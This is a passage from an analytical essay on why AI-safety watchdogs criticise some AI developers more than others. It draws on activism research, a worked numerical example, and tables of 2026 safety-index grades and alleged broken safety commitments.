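Reader interest surely also affects which companies monitors examine, although they rarely discuss it. Their main sanction is publicity, so they need others to report what they find. *Fortune* ran a story about sections missing from OpenAI's system cards, but a national magazine seems very unlikely to do the same for Naver's.

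Monitors' knowledge and concerns also narrow their choices. Stein-Perlman says he worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and his scorecard's categories reflect this. They include preparing for models that scheme against their developers, preventing catastrophic misuse and protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers. A monitor with those priorities has little reason to study the lawsuits that accuse OpenAI and Google of contributing to users' suicides. The Future of Life Institute takes a wider view, and in 2026 it added indicators on serious incidents and military use. It concedes that its domain on current harms still omits a great deal, including effects on education and on people's ability to think for themselves.

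### Choosing the company most likely to listen

In 2024 Stein-Perlman published *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of about twenty requests to the company. He thought Anthropic was the best of the leading developers on safety, and he chose it because it was "most likely to listen to me". He added that a list for any other developer would contain most of the same requests "plus lots more".

Someone who counted the published criticisms without reading that note would have found some twenty complaints about Anthropic and none about its competitors, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the man who wrote them thought the competitors were worse. About half the requests include the words "like all labs", such as those asking Anthropic to give outside auditors good access before release and to free everyone from agreements not to criticise the company.

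A few requests concerned Anthropic in particular. It had committed over a year earlier to set up a programme that pays outsiders for finding problems with its models, but it was now the only leading developer without any such programme. Stein-Perlman noted that other developers were not necessarily keeping this commitment either, since OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves. He also complained that Anthropic had "quietly" raised the threshold for one of its danger levels, without officially updating its policy.

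Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, discussed Stein-Perlman's list with colleagues and wrote a long public reply, but he agreed to little of it. He argued that many of the requests were impossible to carry out because auditors and auditing standards for AI safety did not exist yet. Hatfield-Dodds also said that where Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to do more, the company had usually considered it already and settled on what it thought was the best trade-off. Stein-Perlman later marked the request about paying outsiders as done, but this doesn't show that his list was the reason. Two and a half days after posting the list, he added that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention".

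Hatfield-Dodds also explained why so few of his colleagues argue with critics in public. They have to protect confidential information without saying anything misleading, and he runs his own comments past several colleagues before posting. He called AI safety circles "by far the most hostile" environment he spends time in. One critic replied that Anthropic's plans were hard to defend because they made little sense. Another had often heard that Anthropic's conduct would look better to anyone who knew what happened inside the company, a claim outsiders can't check.

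Companies sometimes invite scrutiny. In a reply in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic asked people to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers". The response was a list of requests, beginning with a request that Anthropic clarify whether it had dropped its old policy of not advancing the frontier with its releases. Such invitations probably affect which companies critics spend their time on.

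### Friends, future employers and donors

Personal ties can discourage criticism of the same companies. Many people who work on AI safety know employees of the developers, and some hope to work there themselves. A researcher who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason not to accuse it of breaking a commitment, and others may not want to embarrass a friend.

A campaigner with PauseAI, a group that wants AI development halted, found these ties so corrupting that they called for a public break. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, the campaigner refuses to attend parties where politeness to the developers' employees is expected, and tells those employees "we will not be friends". The campaigner also invites them to get in touch if they want to "spill dirt", though ending the friendships may make such information harder to get. Stein-Perlman took the opposite approach and sent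 Hatfield-Dodds most of his list two weeks before publishing it. This gave Anthropic time to prepare an answer and probably made it more detailed than one a stranger would have received.

Nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write, so it is very hard to say how much criticism these ties prevent. The accounts come mostly from people who have already fallen out with the companies and may exaggerate.

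Funding can also tie monitors to developers. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits of leading developers. Its donors include employees of those developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees this as a point in AVERI's favour, calling the donors "people who know where the bodies are buried". They may well want more accountability, as he says. But an organisation that depends on such donors could find it awkward to criticise their employers, and giving as individuals only partly removes that problem.

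### OpenAI's subpoenas

Criticising a company can also bring legal trouble. In 2025, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its plan to restructure, to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. Futurism, citing NBC News, reports that at least seven nonprofits were subpoenaed.

Encode was among the first organisations OpenAI subpoenaed. In early August, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin recounts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, then a bill that Encode was trying to get passed.

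OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, and a man delivered the papers to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

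Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics were coordinating with Musk and who was funding their campaigns. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on. He described having a sheriff's deputy serve legal papers as standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

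It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk, a very rich competitor who was suing it, funded these groups. But six of the seven had no part in the case and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". The breadth of the demands is harder to explain, because a list of donors would show whether Musk was paying, while Calvin's private messages about a state bill would be indirect evidence at best. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

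The subpoenas did damage, whether or not that was the intention. Johnston said insurers had refused to insure the Midas Project because of the news coverage, and *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes him suggesting that making a group "uninsurable" is one way to constrain its speech. The demand for records of conversations with former employees could do more lasting harm, because former employees have good reason not to talk to a monitor if they expect its notes to end up with OpenAI's lawyers.

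Neither group stopped its work after the subpoenas. Encode's Calvin published his story as soon as the governor had signed SB 53, and a year later the Midas Project used that law against OpenAI. The publicity also hurt OpenAI somewhat, since some of its own employees publicly questioned the tactic. But both groups were already committed to this work. Someone deciding whether to start a new watchdog would also have noticed the subpoenas, and might have chosen to monitor a different company or to do other work.

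### What monitors have to work with

In October 2025 Field described Johnston as the Midas Project's "sole employee". The announcement of the Seoul tracker eight months earlier had also listed a program manager, so the group may have shrunk. Encode has three people, according to Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI Served Subpoenas and Accused of Intimidation*, though a marketing blog is a weak source for the figure. AVERI is much better funded. At launch it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for a staff of 14.

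Responding to a legal demand for every message to journalists and lawmakers can take a group of one to three people weeks of work. A small staff also limits what kind of monitoring a group can do. One person can compare three system cards with one framework, but grading nine companies on 37 indicators twice a year requires staff to collect the evidence. The Future of Life Institute manages it partly because its reviewers are unpaid.

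Stein-Perlman attempted the larger job alone with AI Lab Watch, which he launched on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one redone from scratch, according to *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, and opened another site on companies' risk assessments. By then he was scoring seven companies, but he warned that he stood by "the words more than the numbers".

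Four months later he stopped maintaining the site. A notice there says he may return to it or hand it to someone else. The Future of Life Institute still uses his record of companies' published safety research, but for its 2026 index it had to add research published since his last update.

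## Why might critics aim at companies with good reputations?

Stein-Perlman addressed his requests to Anthropic because he expected it to listen, though he thought its competitors were worse. People who campaign against sweatshops or pollution have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have studied which companies they target. Several studies find that a good reputation attracts campaigns, while others find that activists target the worst offenders. The findings differ partly because researchers mean different things by "reputation".

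### What a target's good name offers its critics

When a company claims to be virtuous, critics can compare its conduct with that claim. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for a boycott of StarKist tuna and accused the brand's owner, Heinz, of needlessly killing dolphins with its fishing equipment. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, recount that the institute's director did not claim the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. He wanted people to connect dead dolphins with a company that presented itself as "health-conscious and caring". The same accusation would probably have done less harm to a company that had not presented itself this way.

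Safety commitments make it easier for critics to compare a company's conduct with what it said it would do, as OpenAI's promised risk tiers did for The Midas Project. A company that has made no commitments may be more reckless, but nobody can accuse it of breaking them. Its critics first have to persuade people that the risk is unacceptable, which takes longer and makes a weaker news story.

Famous targets also bring critics a larger audience. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, and that a boycott's effectiveness depends more on media attention than on petition signatures. He studied 133 American boycotts launched between 1990 and 2005. According to a Kellogg School of Management summary, boycotts of highly admired companies quickly drew more coverage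 than those of low-ranked or unranked ones.

Some activists care more about reaching an audience than about changing the company they criticise. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, describe corporations as public platforms that activist groups use to spread their message. A campaigner who wants Congress to regulate AI has a reason to criticise OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, even if the company never responds.

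The remaining reason, which comes from Stein-Perlman, is that a company that worries about its reputation may be more likely to give in to critics. According to earlier research summarised by Amer and Bonardi, companies tend to address the issues activists raise when the risk to their reputation is high, and have less incentive to do so when it is low.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies with the best reputations give way most readily. McDonnell and King examined 221 cases in which activists had called for a boycott of a listed company. Companies with better reputations reacted more strongly, but by issuing more press releases about their good works, such as donations and disaster relief. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. Admired companies that had already advertised many good works were less inclined to respond this way, and McDonnell and King think such companies feel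 protected.

Concessions followed a different pattern. King (2008) found that about a quarter of the boycotts studied won a concession, and that boycotts were more likely to succeed if the company's reputation had already come under attack and its sales were falling. So a company with an excellent reputation may feel safer ignoring its critics than one whose reputation is declining.

A critic might also choose a company because it always refuses activists' demands. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists are most likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to them, and least likely to target those in between. Receptive companies offer a good chance of a concession. A company that always refuses presumably makes a convincing villain, which helps a campaign recruit supporters and get media coverage.

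### What a campaign is worth

Monitors must also decide whether an investigation is worth the effort. Volden and Wiseman (2015) analyse this decision with a formal model in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*. In the model, a government sets a standard that it can barely enforce, and a company decides whether to meet it. An activist then decides whether to spend effort finding out what the company did and telling the market. If the company expects no activist to find this worthwhile, it has little reason to meet the standard.

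A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a monitor might choose between two companies. Suppose the value of a campaign is the chance that the monitor can document the charge, times the chance that the company then changes its conduct, times the harm this avoids. Company A has a good reputation and has published detailed promises. Company B has a poor reputation and few promises, and its conduct is four times as harmful.

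| Situation | Company | Chance of documenting the charge | Chance of change | Harm avoided | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation is the only sanction | A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.4 |
| | B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.4 |
| A regulator acts on half of documented charges | A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| | B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | 4 |
| The regulator acts and disclosure is compulsory | A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
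| | B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 |

If damage to reputation is the only sanction, a campaign against A is worth six times as much as one against B, even though B does more harm. The two campaigns would be equally worthwhile only if B's conduct were 24 times as harmful as A's. A monitor can therefore reasonably spend its time on A even if it believes B is more dangerous.

If a regulator acts on half of all charges, whichever company is accused, A is no longer the better target. A charge against B can then have consequences even if B doesn't care about its reputation, so the two campaigns are worth the same. If B must also disclose as much as A does, the monitor should clearly target B instead.

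Compulsory disclosure without the regulator would achieve much less. It would raise the value of a campaign against B from 0.4 to 1.6, still below A's 2.4, because monitors could document what B does but B would be no more responsive to public pressure. If B were as responsive as A, each campaign would be worth 2.4 even without the regulator or compulsory disclosure.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the investigation and any effect on other companies. It also assumes the monitor knows the three quantities, when in practice it would be guessing at all of them. The harm a developer might do is especially hard to estimate, and critics who estimated B's at 400 would be right, by this calculation, to pursue B.

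### How a good name can make a company relax

The example assumes that a company with a good reputation is more responsive. The economists Jose Miguel Abito, David Besanko and Daniel Diermeier instead derive a company's responsiveness from its own interests. Their result partly contradicts the case for targeting reputable companies.

Abito, Besanko and Diermeier set out the reasoning in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, a preliminary draft from 2014. Their model has one company, one activist and three periods. The company's business causes some harm that no law restricts or taxes. In each period the company can pay to reduce the harm voluntarily, which the economists call private regulation. This makes its reputation more likely to improve. The activist cares only about reducing the harm and can pay for a campaign that lowers the company's reputation. Reputation means how customers,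 employees and public authorities perceive the company as a corporate citizen, and that perception may be wrong.

The result depends on the assumption that a better reputation always raises profit, but by less with each improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company earns an extra $10 million a year by moving from a bad reputation to a middling one, but only $2 million more by moving from middling to excellent. Once its reputation is middling, it has less to gain from improving further, so it makes less effort. A description of *Corporate Reputation and Social Activism*, a later book by the same economists, Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, calls this coasting.

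The activist can prevent coasting in two ways. The threat to the company's reputation leads it to do more immediately, as insurance, because losing a step in reputation hurts it more than gaining one helps. If the campaign damages the company's reputation anyway, the company has more to gain from repairing it and works harder in the next period. The activist therefore benefits from the damage itself, an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone who thinks public criticism simply informs people.

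If each improvement in reputation were worth as much as the last, the activist would have no reason to campaign. If each were worth more than the last, the activist would do better to help the company build its reputation, because a company with a better reputation would then make more effort.

*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) considers an activist choosing between two companies. When the companies are in different industries, the activist tends to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to its reputation. The paper uses this sensitivity to explain secondary targeting, in which activists attack a well-known consumer brand instead of the suppliers that cause the harm, which may have no public reputation to lose.

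The activist in the model prefers companies with weaker reputations, which conflicts with the idea that companies with good reputations make good targets. If a respected bank and a disreputable mining company depended equally on public opinion, the activist would prefer the mining company, because it has more to gain from improving. By King and McDonnell's reasoning, the bank would be the better target, because its misconduct would surprise people more.

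The conflict shrinks if the bank depends more on its reputation, as banks probably do. The activist in the model may then choose the bank too. Companies often have good reputations because they need them and have invested in them, so activists who look for companies sensitive to reputational damage will often end up targeting reputable ones. In the 2014 draft, Abito and colleagues interpret King and McDonnell's finding as evidence that activists prefer companies for which reputation is more valuable, such as well-known brands.

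But this doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because the model treats a broken promise like any other harm and leaves out the extra damage that hypocrisy can do. If the public punishes a company more harshly for breaking its own promises, a good reputation can attract campaigns even when it makes the company complacent.

### Boycotts in the United States

King and McDonnell used American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to test whether a good reputation protects companies or exposes them. According to Sharon Gilad's review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly reviews, reputation might work as a halo, so that activists leave a well-regarded company alone or forgive its lapses, or as a liability, because activists seek out such companies.

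The evidence supported the liability hypothesis. Activists were more likely to boycott a company if it had a better reputation beforehand, and if it had made more announcements about its social responsibility in the previous six months. The two findings have different implications for AI developers.

Gilad was not surprised by the finding on reputation, because a company's general reputation mostly reflects its profitability and commercial success. McDonnell and King's related study of the same period used one such measure, *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the "Most Admired Companies", which is based on the opinions of executives and industry analysts. A company can rank high because it is well run and profitable, which is different from having a good reputation for safety.

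The finding on announcements is closer to AI developers' situation, and Gilad found it more troubling. If responsible companies attract more pressure than irresponsible ones, the irresponsible ones have little reason to improve. She suggested a less troubling explanation, that announcements may not reflect how a company behaves and activists may see through them. The researchers counted what companies said about themselves, so boycotters may have been punishing companies for boasting rather than for behaving well.

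Company size is an alternative explanation, since large companies tend to be better known and employ more people to write press releases. Among the 221 cases in McDonnell and King's related study, a company's size had a correlation of 0.42 with its reputation and 0.30 with its number of announcements before the boycott. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Some of the apparent effect of reputation could therefore come from size. McDonnell and King cite their work on targeting as showing that both size and reputation are significantly related to a company's chance of facing a boycott. Size is therefore part of the explanation, but it remains unclear how much a good reputation adds among companies of equal size.

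The targets in the related study leaned towards admired companies. About 37% of them did not appear in *Fortune*'s ranking, but the averages McDonnell and King report imply that over 60% of those that did were in the top third. If activists had picked ranked companies at random, about 33% would have been.

Activists may choose famous targets less often than it appears. The researchers found the boycotts by searching six national newspapers, and they acknowledge that newspapers give more attention to campaigns against high-profile organisations. A boycott of an obscure company would be missing from the data if none of the six papers reported it.

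### Sweatshops and greenhouse gases

Tim Bartley and Curtis Child checked which of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies faced anti-sweatshop campaigns between 1993 and 2000. Activists named only a few of the large clothing companies, although Bartley says in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) that critics could credibly have accused nearly all of them of benefiting from sweatshops.

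Activists campaigning about conditions in foreign factories tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations. They were almost certain to target a company with all three traits. Surprisingly, companies that relied heavily on foreign factories were not necessarily likelier targets. Bartley suggests that visibility and a good reputation made some companies more "shameable" than others.

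Bartley and Child took their data on campaigns from trade journals, which are written for people in the industry and probably favour household names less than national newspapers do. In that respect, their evidence is better than the evidence on boycotts. It is less certain that the famous companies behaved no worse than the rest. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and Child suspected that companies built around marketing a brand were "more ruthless than the others" in squeezing their suppliers. If so, activists may have targeted some of these companies for their conduct rather than their fame.

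According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, activists also became more likely to target a company once someone had already done so. Later campaigners can reuse the evidence, and the public already knows the story, as happened with Nike. So a company first targeted partly by chance could draw criticism for years.

Environmental activists have chosen their targets differently. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, Lenox and Eesley (2009) studied campaigns against American companies from 1988 to 2003. Abito and colleagues report that they found activists tended to target companies with higher greenhouse gas emissions. One would hope for this from critics who want to reduce harm, and it fits the economists' model, in which the activist campaigns less intensely against a company that does more to limit the damage.

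Activists may have focused on harm here because emissions are relatively easy to measure. A campaigner can say that one power company emits twice as much as another without relying on either company's promises. Conditions in a subcontractor's factory on another continent are much harder to compare. In terms of the worked example, measurement makes it more likely that critics can document a charge against companies that have promised little.

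An investor can also put pressure on a company without embarrassing it. Barko, Cremers and Renneboog, in *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, examined the records of a large fund that buys shares in companies and privately presses them to behave more responsibly. It typically chose large, visible companies that were doing well financially but had low environmental, social and governance scores. Like the anti-sweatshop movement, the fund targeted prominent companies, but it also looked for poor records. As a shareholder, it could talk to management directly, so it had less need for a gap between a company's image and its conduct that would attract press coverage.

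### Investors who dislike good works

Some critics target socially responsible companies because they object to spending on social responsibility. Activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and press its managers for changes that will raise the share price, are one example. In *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms*, DesJardine, Marti and Durand (2020) studied the funds' American campaigns from 2000 to 2016. The funds were more likely to target companies that scored higher on social responsibility. The researchers argue that this was because the funds saw such spending as a sign that managers were wasting money.

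The effect was moderate. Institutional Investor reports that a company's chance of becoming a target rose from 3% to 5% when its social-responsibility score was two standard deviations above average, a level few companies would reach. The magazine's opening line rounds this up to "twice as likely". Most companies with high scores were still not targeted by such funds.

The relationship was weaker in industries where high spending on social responsibility was normal. It was stronger where managers talked vaguely about finances, often using words such as "could" and "should". Rodolphe Durand, one of the researchers, said that a fund hoping for a return within 18 months may think such a company is looking too far ahead. He advised companies to be serious about their plans and explain them clearly.

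An activist who boycotts a company for hypocrisy wants it to live up to its claims, while a hedge fund may want it to stop doing the good works it claims credit for. Both kinds of campaign produce a statistical link between good works and attacks, so the link can't show that critics are enforcing promises. Similarly, a count of hostile articles about an AI developer could include both a safety researcher's criticism that it tested a model too little before release and an investor's criticism that it delayed the release to run tests.

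### An industry of about ten companies

The anti-sweatshop movement could ignore most of the 151 companies in Bartley and Child's study. Monitors of AI developers have far fewer companies to choose from, and a grading index can cover nearly all the leading ones. Which companies monitors choose therefore matters less for grades than for breach allegations and long investigations.

With so few companies, it is also very hard to test statistically why some attract more criticism. Suppose that five of ten developers had average scores for social responsibility and the other five scored two standard deviations higher. If the 3% and 5% from the hedge fund study were yearly chances, funds would target one of the first five about every seven years and one of the others about every four. It would take decades to tell this difference from luck. Public criticism of AI developers is much more frequent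 than hedge fund campaigns, but the companies also differ in size, fame and how detailed their promises are, so it is still hard to tell which difference draws the criticism.

Comparing AI developers can help a little in distinguishing the possible motives. In clothing, companies with prominent brands often had good reputations too, but prominent AI developers sometimes don't. Meta is famous but got a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute, while Anthropic got the best grade. If monitors mainly wanted an audience, we would expect them to criticize Meta a great deal. If they mainly looked for a gap between claims and conduct, or for a company that would listen, we would expect them to concentrate on Anthropic.

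AI developers compete with one another, so the economists' result for companies in different industries is a poor guide to them. Abito and colleagues also considered two competitors in the same industry. When the companies sell clearly different products, the activist tends to target the one inclined to do more private regulation, such as the market leader or the company that plans further ahead. When the products are nearly interchangeable, as with commodities, the activist targets the one inclined to do less, probably because burdening the more careful company would drive its customers to the less careful one.

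AI models fall somewhere between these cases. Programmers who pay for access to one model can often switch to another with modest effort, which makes the models look like commodities. But people who use a chatbot every day may grow attached to it, and a hospital or bank may pay extra for a developer it trusts. So monitors might do well to press the more careful developer over its consumer products and the less careful one over its sales to programmers, but nobody has tested this.

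The assumption of diminishing returns may also fail for AI developers. Some researchers will only work for the company they consider the safest. If there are enough such researchers, moving from second place to first in safety reputation could benefit a developer more than moving from sixth to fifth, and a safety-minded critic might achieve more by praising the leader's progress than by attacking the leader. This would apply only near the top, since a developer in sixth place is unlikely to hire those researchers either way.

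*Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how activists in other industries also turned to the suppliers and distributors of companies that ordinary campaigns did not threaten, often with success. AI developers depend on other companies for chips, data centres and access to customers, and some of those companies are well known themselves. But a supplier to several developers may have little interest in policing one of them, and a developer that owns its data centres and apps leaves critics fewer suppliers and distributors to target.

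## Which AI developers draw the most criticism?

Research on boycotts suggests that critics of AI companies would concentrate on Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. Whether they do depends on the measure. Grades show how harshly monitors judge each company on the same criteria. Counts of breach allegations show how often monitors accuse a company of breaking a commitment, and press coverage shows how much of this criticism reaches the public.

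### Grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In July 2026 the worst grades went to companies with little reputation for safety to lose. The table gives the overall results and the grades for two of the six domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
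| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

On this scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The Future of Life Institute's full report lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place in the text but as C in the scorecard. The C is consistent with the other eight grades, which the institute evidently rounded down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

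If critics were hardest on the most reputable companies, the order would be roughly the reverse. The comparison is somewhat circular, though, since Anthropic's good reputation may come partly from repeatedly ranking first in indexes like this one. Mistral's low standing doesn't depend on the index in the same way. According to the reviewers, its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

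The index also rewards companies for publishing things, which could favour the ones that talk most about safety. The domain on current harms is less open to this objection, since it covers how models score on safety tests and what damage they have reportedly done. Anthropic still comes first there, while xAI and Mistral share last place, but Meta drops below Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that even a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave once they install it.

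The companies that publish least get the lowest grades but also the least detailed criticism. Anthropic received recommendations specific to it, such as restoring its pause pledge and replacing its qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

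The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. The institute says they explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". Anthropic had at least kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

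This looks like a stricter standard for the company with the best reputation, but there are more innocent explanations. Anthropic moved into national security work early, and the reviewers had a reported incident to consider. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given a rather unsatisfying answer about its possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. The criticism can't have hurt Anthropic much, since it still got the best grade of the nine for current harms.

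When the institute complains that leaders' reassuring words don't match their companies' conduct, it names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, not Anthropic.

### Breach allegations

The index grades every company, but monitors accuse only some of breaking promises. Several critics have published lists of alleged broken promises, and Stein-Perlman kept one on AI Lab Watch. A reader of *New page*, his announcement of the list, was pleasantly surprised by how short the Google DeepMind section was and asked how significant that was.

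Stein-Perlman thought it meant a little. He said that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that people around him heard more about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also speak publicly and make commitments more often, which he considered good, but this gives critics more to fault. He knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Musk's personal conduct, "since they never talk about safety stuff", but he warned readers not to conclude that xAI was trustworthy. He had wanted to compare the companies overall, but gave up because he had little confidence in his judgement.

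*Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. It lists four inconsistencies for Anthropic and four for OpenAI, not counting a duplicate entry. Few of them are broken safety commitments. Three of Anthropic's four contrast general statements about danger or regulation with its lobbying in California. Two of OpenAI's contrast Altman's early warnings about AI with his later, calmer ones, a change of view that need not break any promise. Only one entry is about how a company would develop its models. It contrasts Anthropic's supposed promise not to advance the state of the art with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

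The Midas Project's cases are better documented, but they also show how much the count depends on what is included. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes one case each for OpenAI and Google, two for Anthropic, and several failings at xAI. Both Anthropic cases concern changes to the rules, so Anthropic does badly in a count of complaints but doesn't appear in a count of broken promises. It dropped its pause pledge, and it wrote a thinner document to satisfy California's new law while its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important, "not because it's the worst", but because current laws can't deal with it.

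A smaller sample with a fixed rule gives a fairer comparison. A charge counts if an outsider publicly accused one of the nine companies in the index of breaking a specific safety promise. Complaints that a promise is too weak don't count, and neither do accusations about promises the company had already openly withdrawn. Each promise counts once per company, however many models were affected. The sample covers well-known cases from 2024 to September 2026 and is certainly incomplete.

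In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The following spring the Center for AI Safety relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. This is one of the few charges that compare several companies on the same promise, and both Anthropic, which has the best safety reputation of the four, and Meta, which has the worst, failed to keep it.

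Google DeepMind drew criticism in August 2025 over a delayed safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project thought that, if so, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

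| Year | Company | What the company had reportedly promised | Who made or reported the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | To let governments test models before release | Politico, via the Center for AI Safety |
| 2024 | OpenAI | To give 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI | *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the work |
| 2024 | Anthropic | To pay outsiders for finding problems with its models | Stein-Perlman |
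| 2024 | Anthropic | Not to advance the state of the art | ControlAI |
| 2025 | Meta, xAI, Mistral and seven others | To publish a safety framework that met the Seoul terms | The Midas Project |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | To report on the safety of its models (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | British lawmakers, in Fortune |
| 2025 | xAI | To share evaluation results (Grok 4) | Stelling and colleagues |
| 2025 | xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test | Gallagher |
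| 2026 | OpenAI | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour (GPT-5.3-Codex) | The Midas Project, in Fortune |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | To evaluate materially stronger models (Deep Think) | Gallagher |
| 2026 | OpenAI | To assign risk tiers to new models | The Midas Project, in *Fortune* |

The companies dispute some of these charges, and a few may be wrong. The next table shows the number of charges against each company and how much it had promised, counting the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the company's own safety framework. According to METR, five of the nine companies had published such a framework by December 2025.

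| Company | Overall grade in 2026 | Sets of promises | Charges in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | C+ | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | F | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | D+ | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral | F | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | 0 |

Z.ai also missed the Seoul deadline, so it may well be one of the seven others and deserve a 1. Some companies near the bottom have signed other commitments, but one of the institute's reviewers dismissed these as "generic".

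The four companies that made all three sets of promises average 2.75 charges. Mistral and Z.ai, which made one set each, average 0.5. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made none of these promises, have no charges. The number of charges is less closely related to a company's result in the index than to how many sets of promises it made. xAI failed the index and has as many charges as Anthropic, which came first.

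xAI is the most informative case. When Stein-Perlman announced his list, he knew of no incidents there because the company never talked about safety. In 2025 its Seoul deadline arrived and it published a framework of its own, and all three of its charges date from that year. Its reputation for safety hadn't improved in the meantime. It had simply made promises that monitors could check. xAI was also releasing more capable models by then, which would have attracted some scrutiny anyway.

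There are so few charges that small decisions about which to include can greatly change a company's count. One of Anthropic's three charges comes from Stein-Perlman's list of requests, which he addressed only to Anthropic. Another comes from ControlAI and depends on a promise that some Anthropic employees say the company never made. Without those two, Anthropic would have one. If only the Midas Project's own charges counted, OpenAI and xAI would have two each, Google, Meta and Mistral would have one each, and Anthropic would have none.

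### Why OpenAI heads the list

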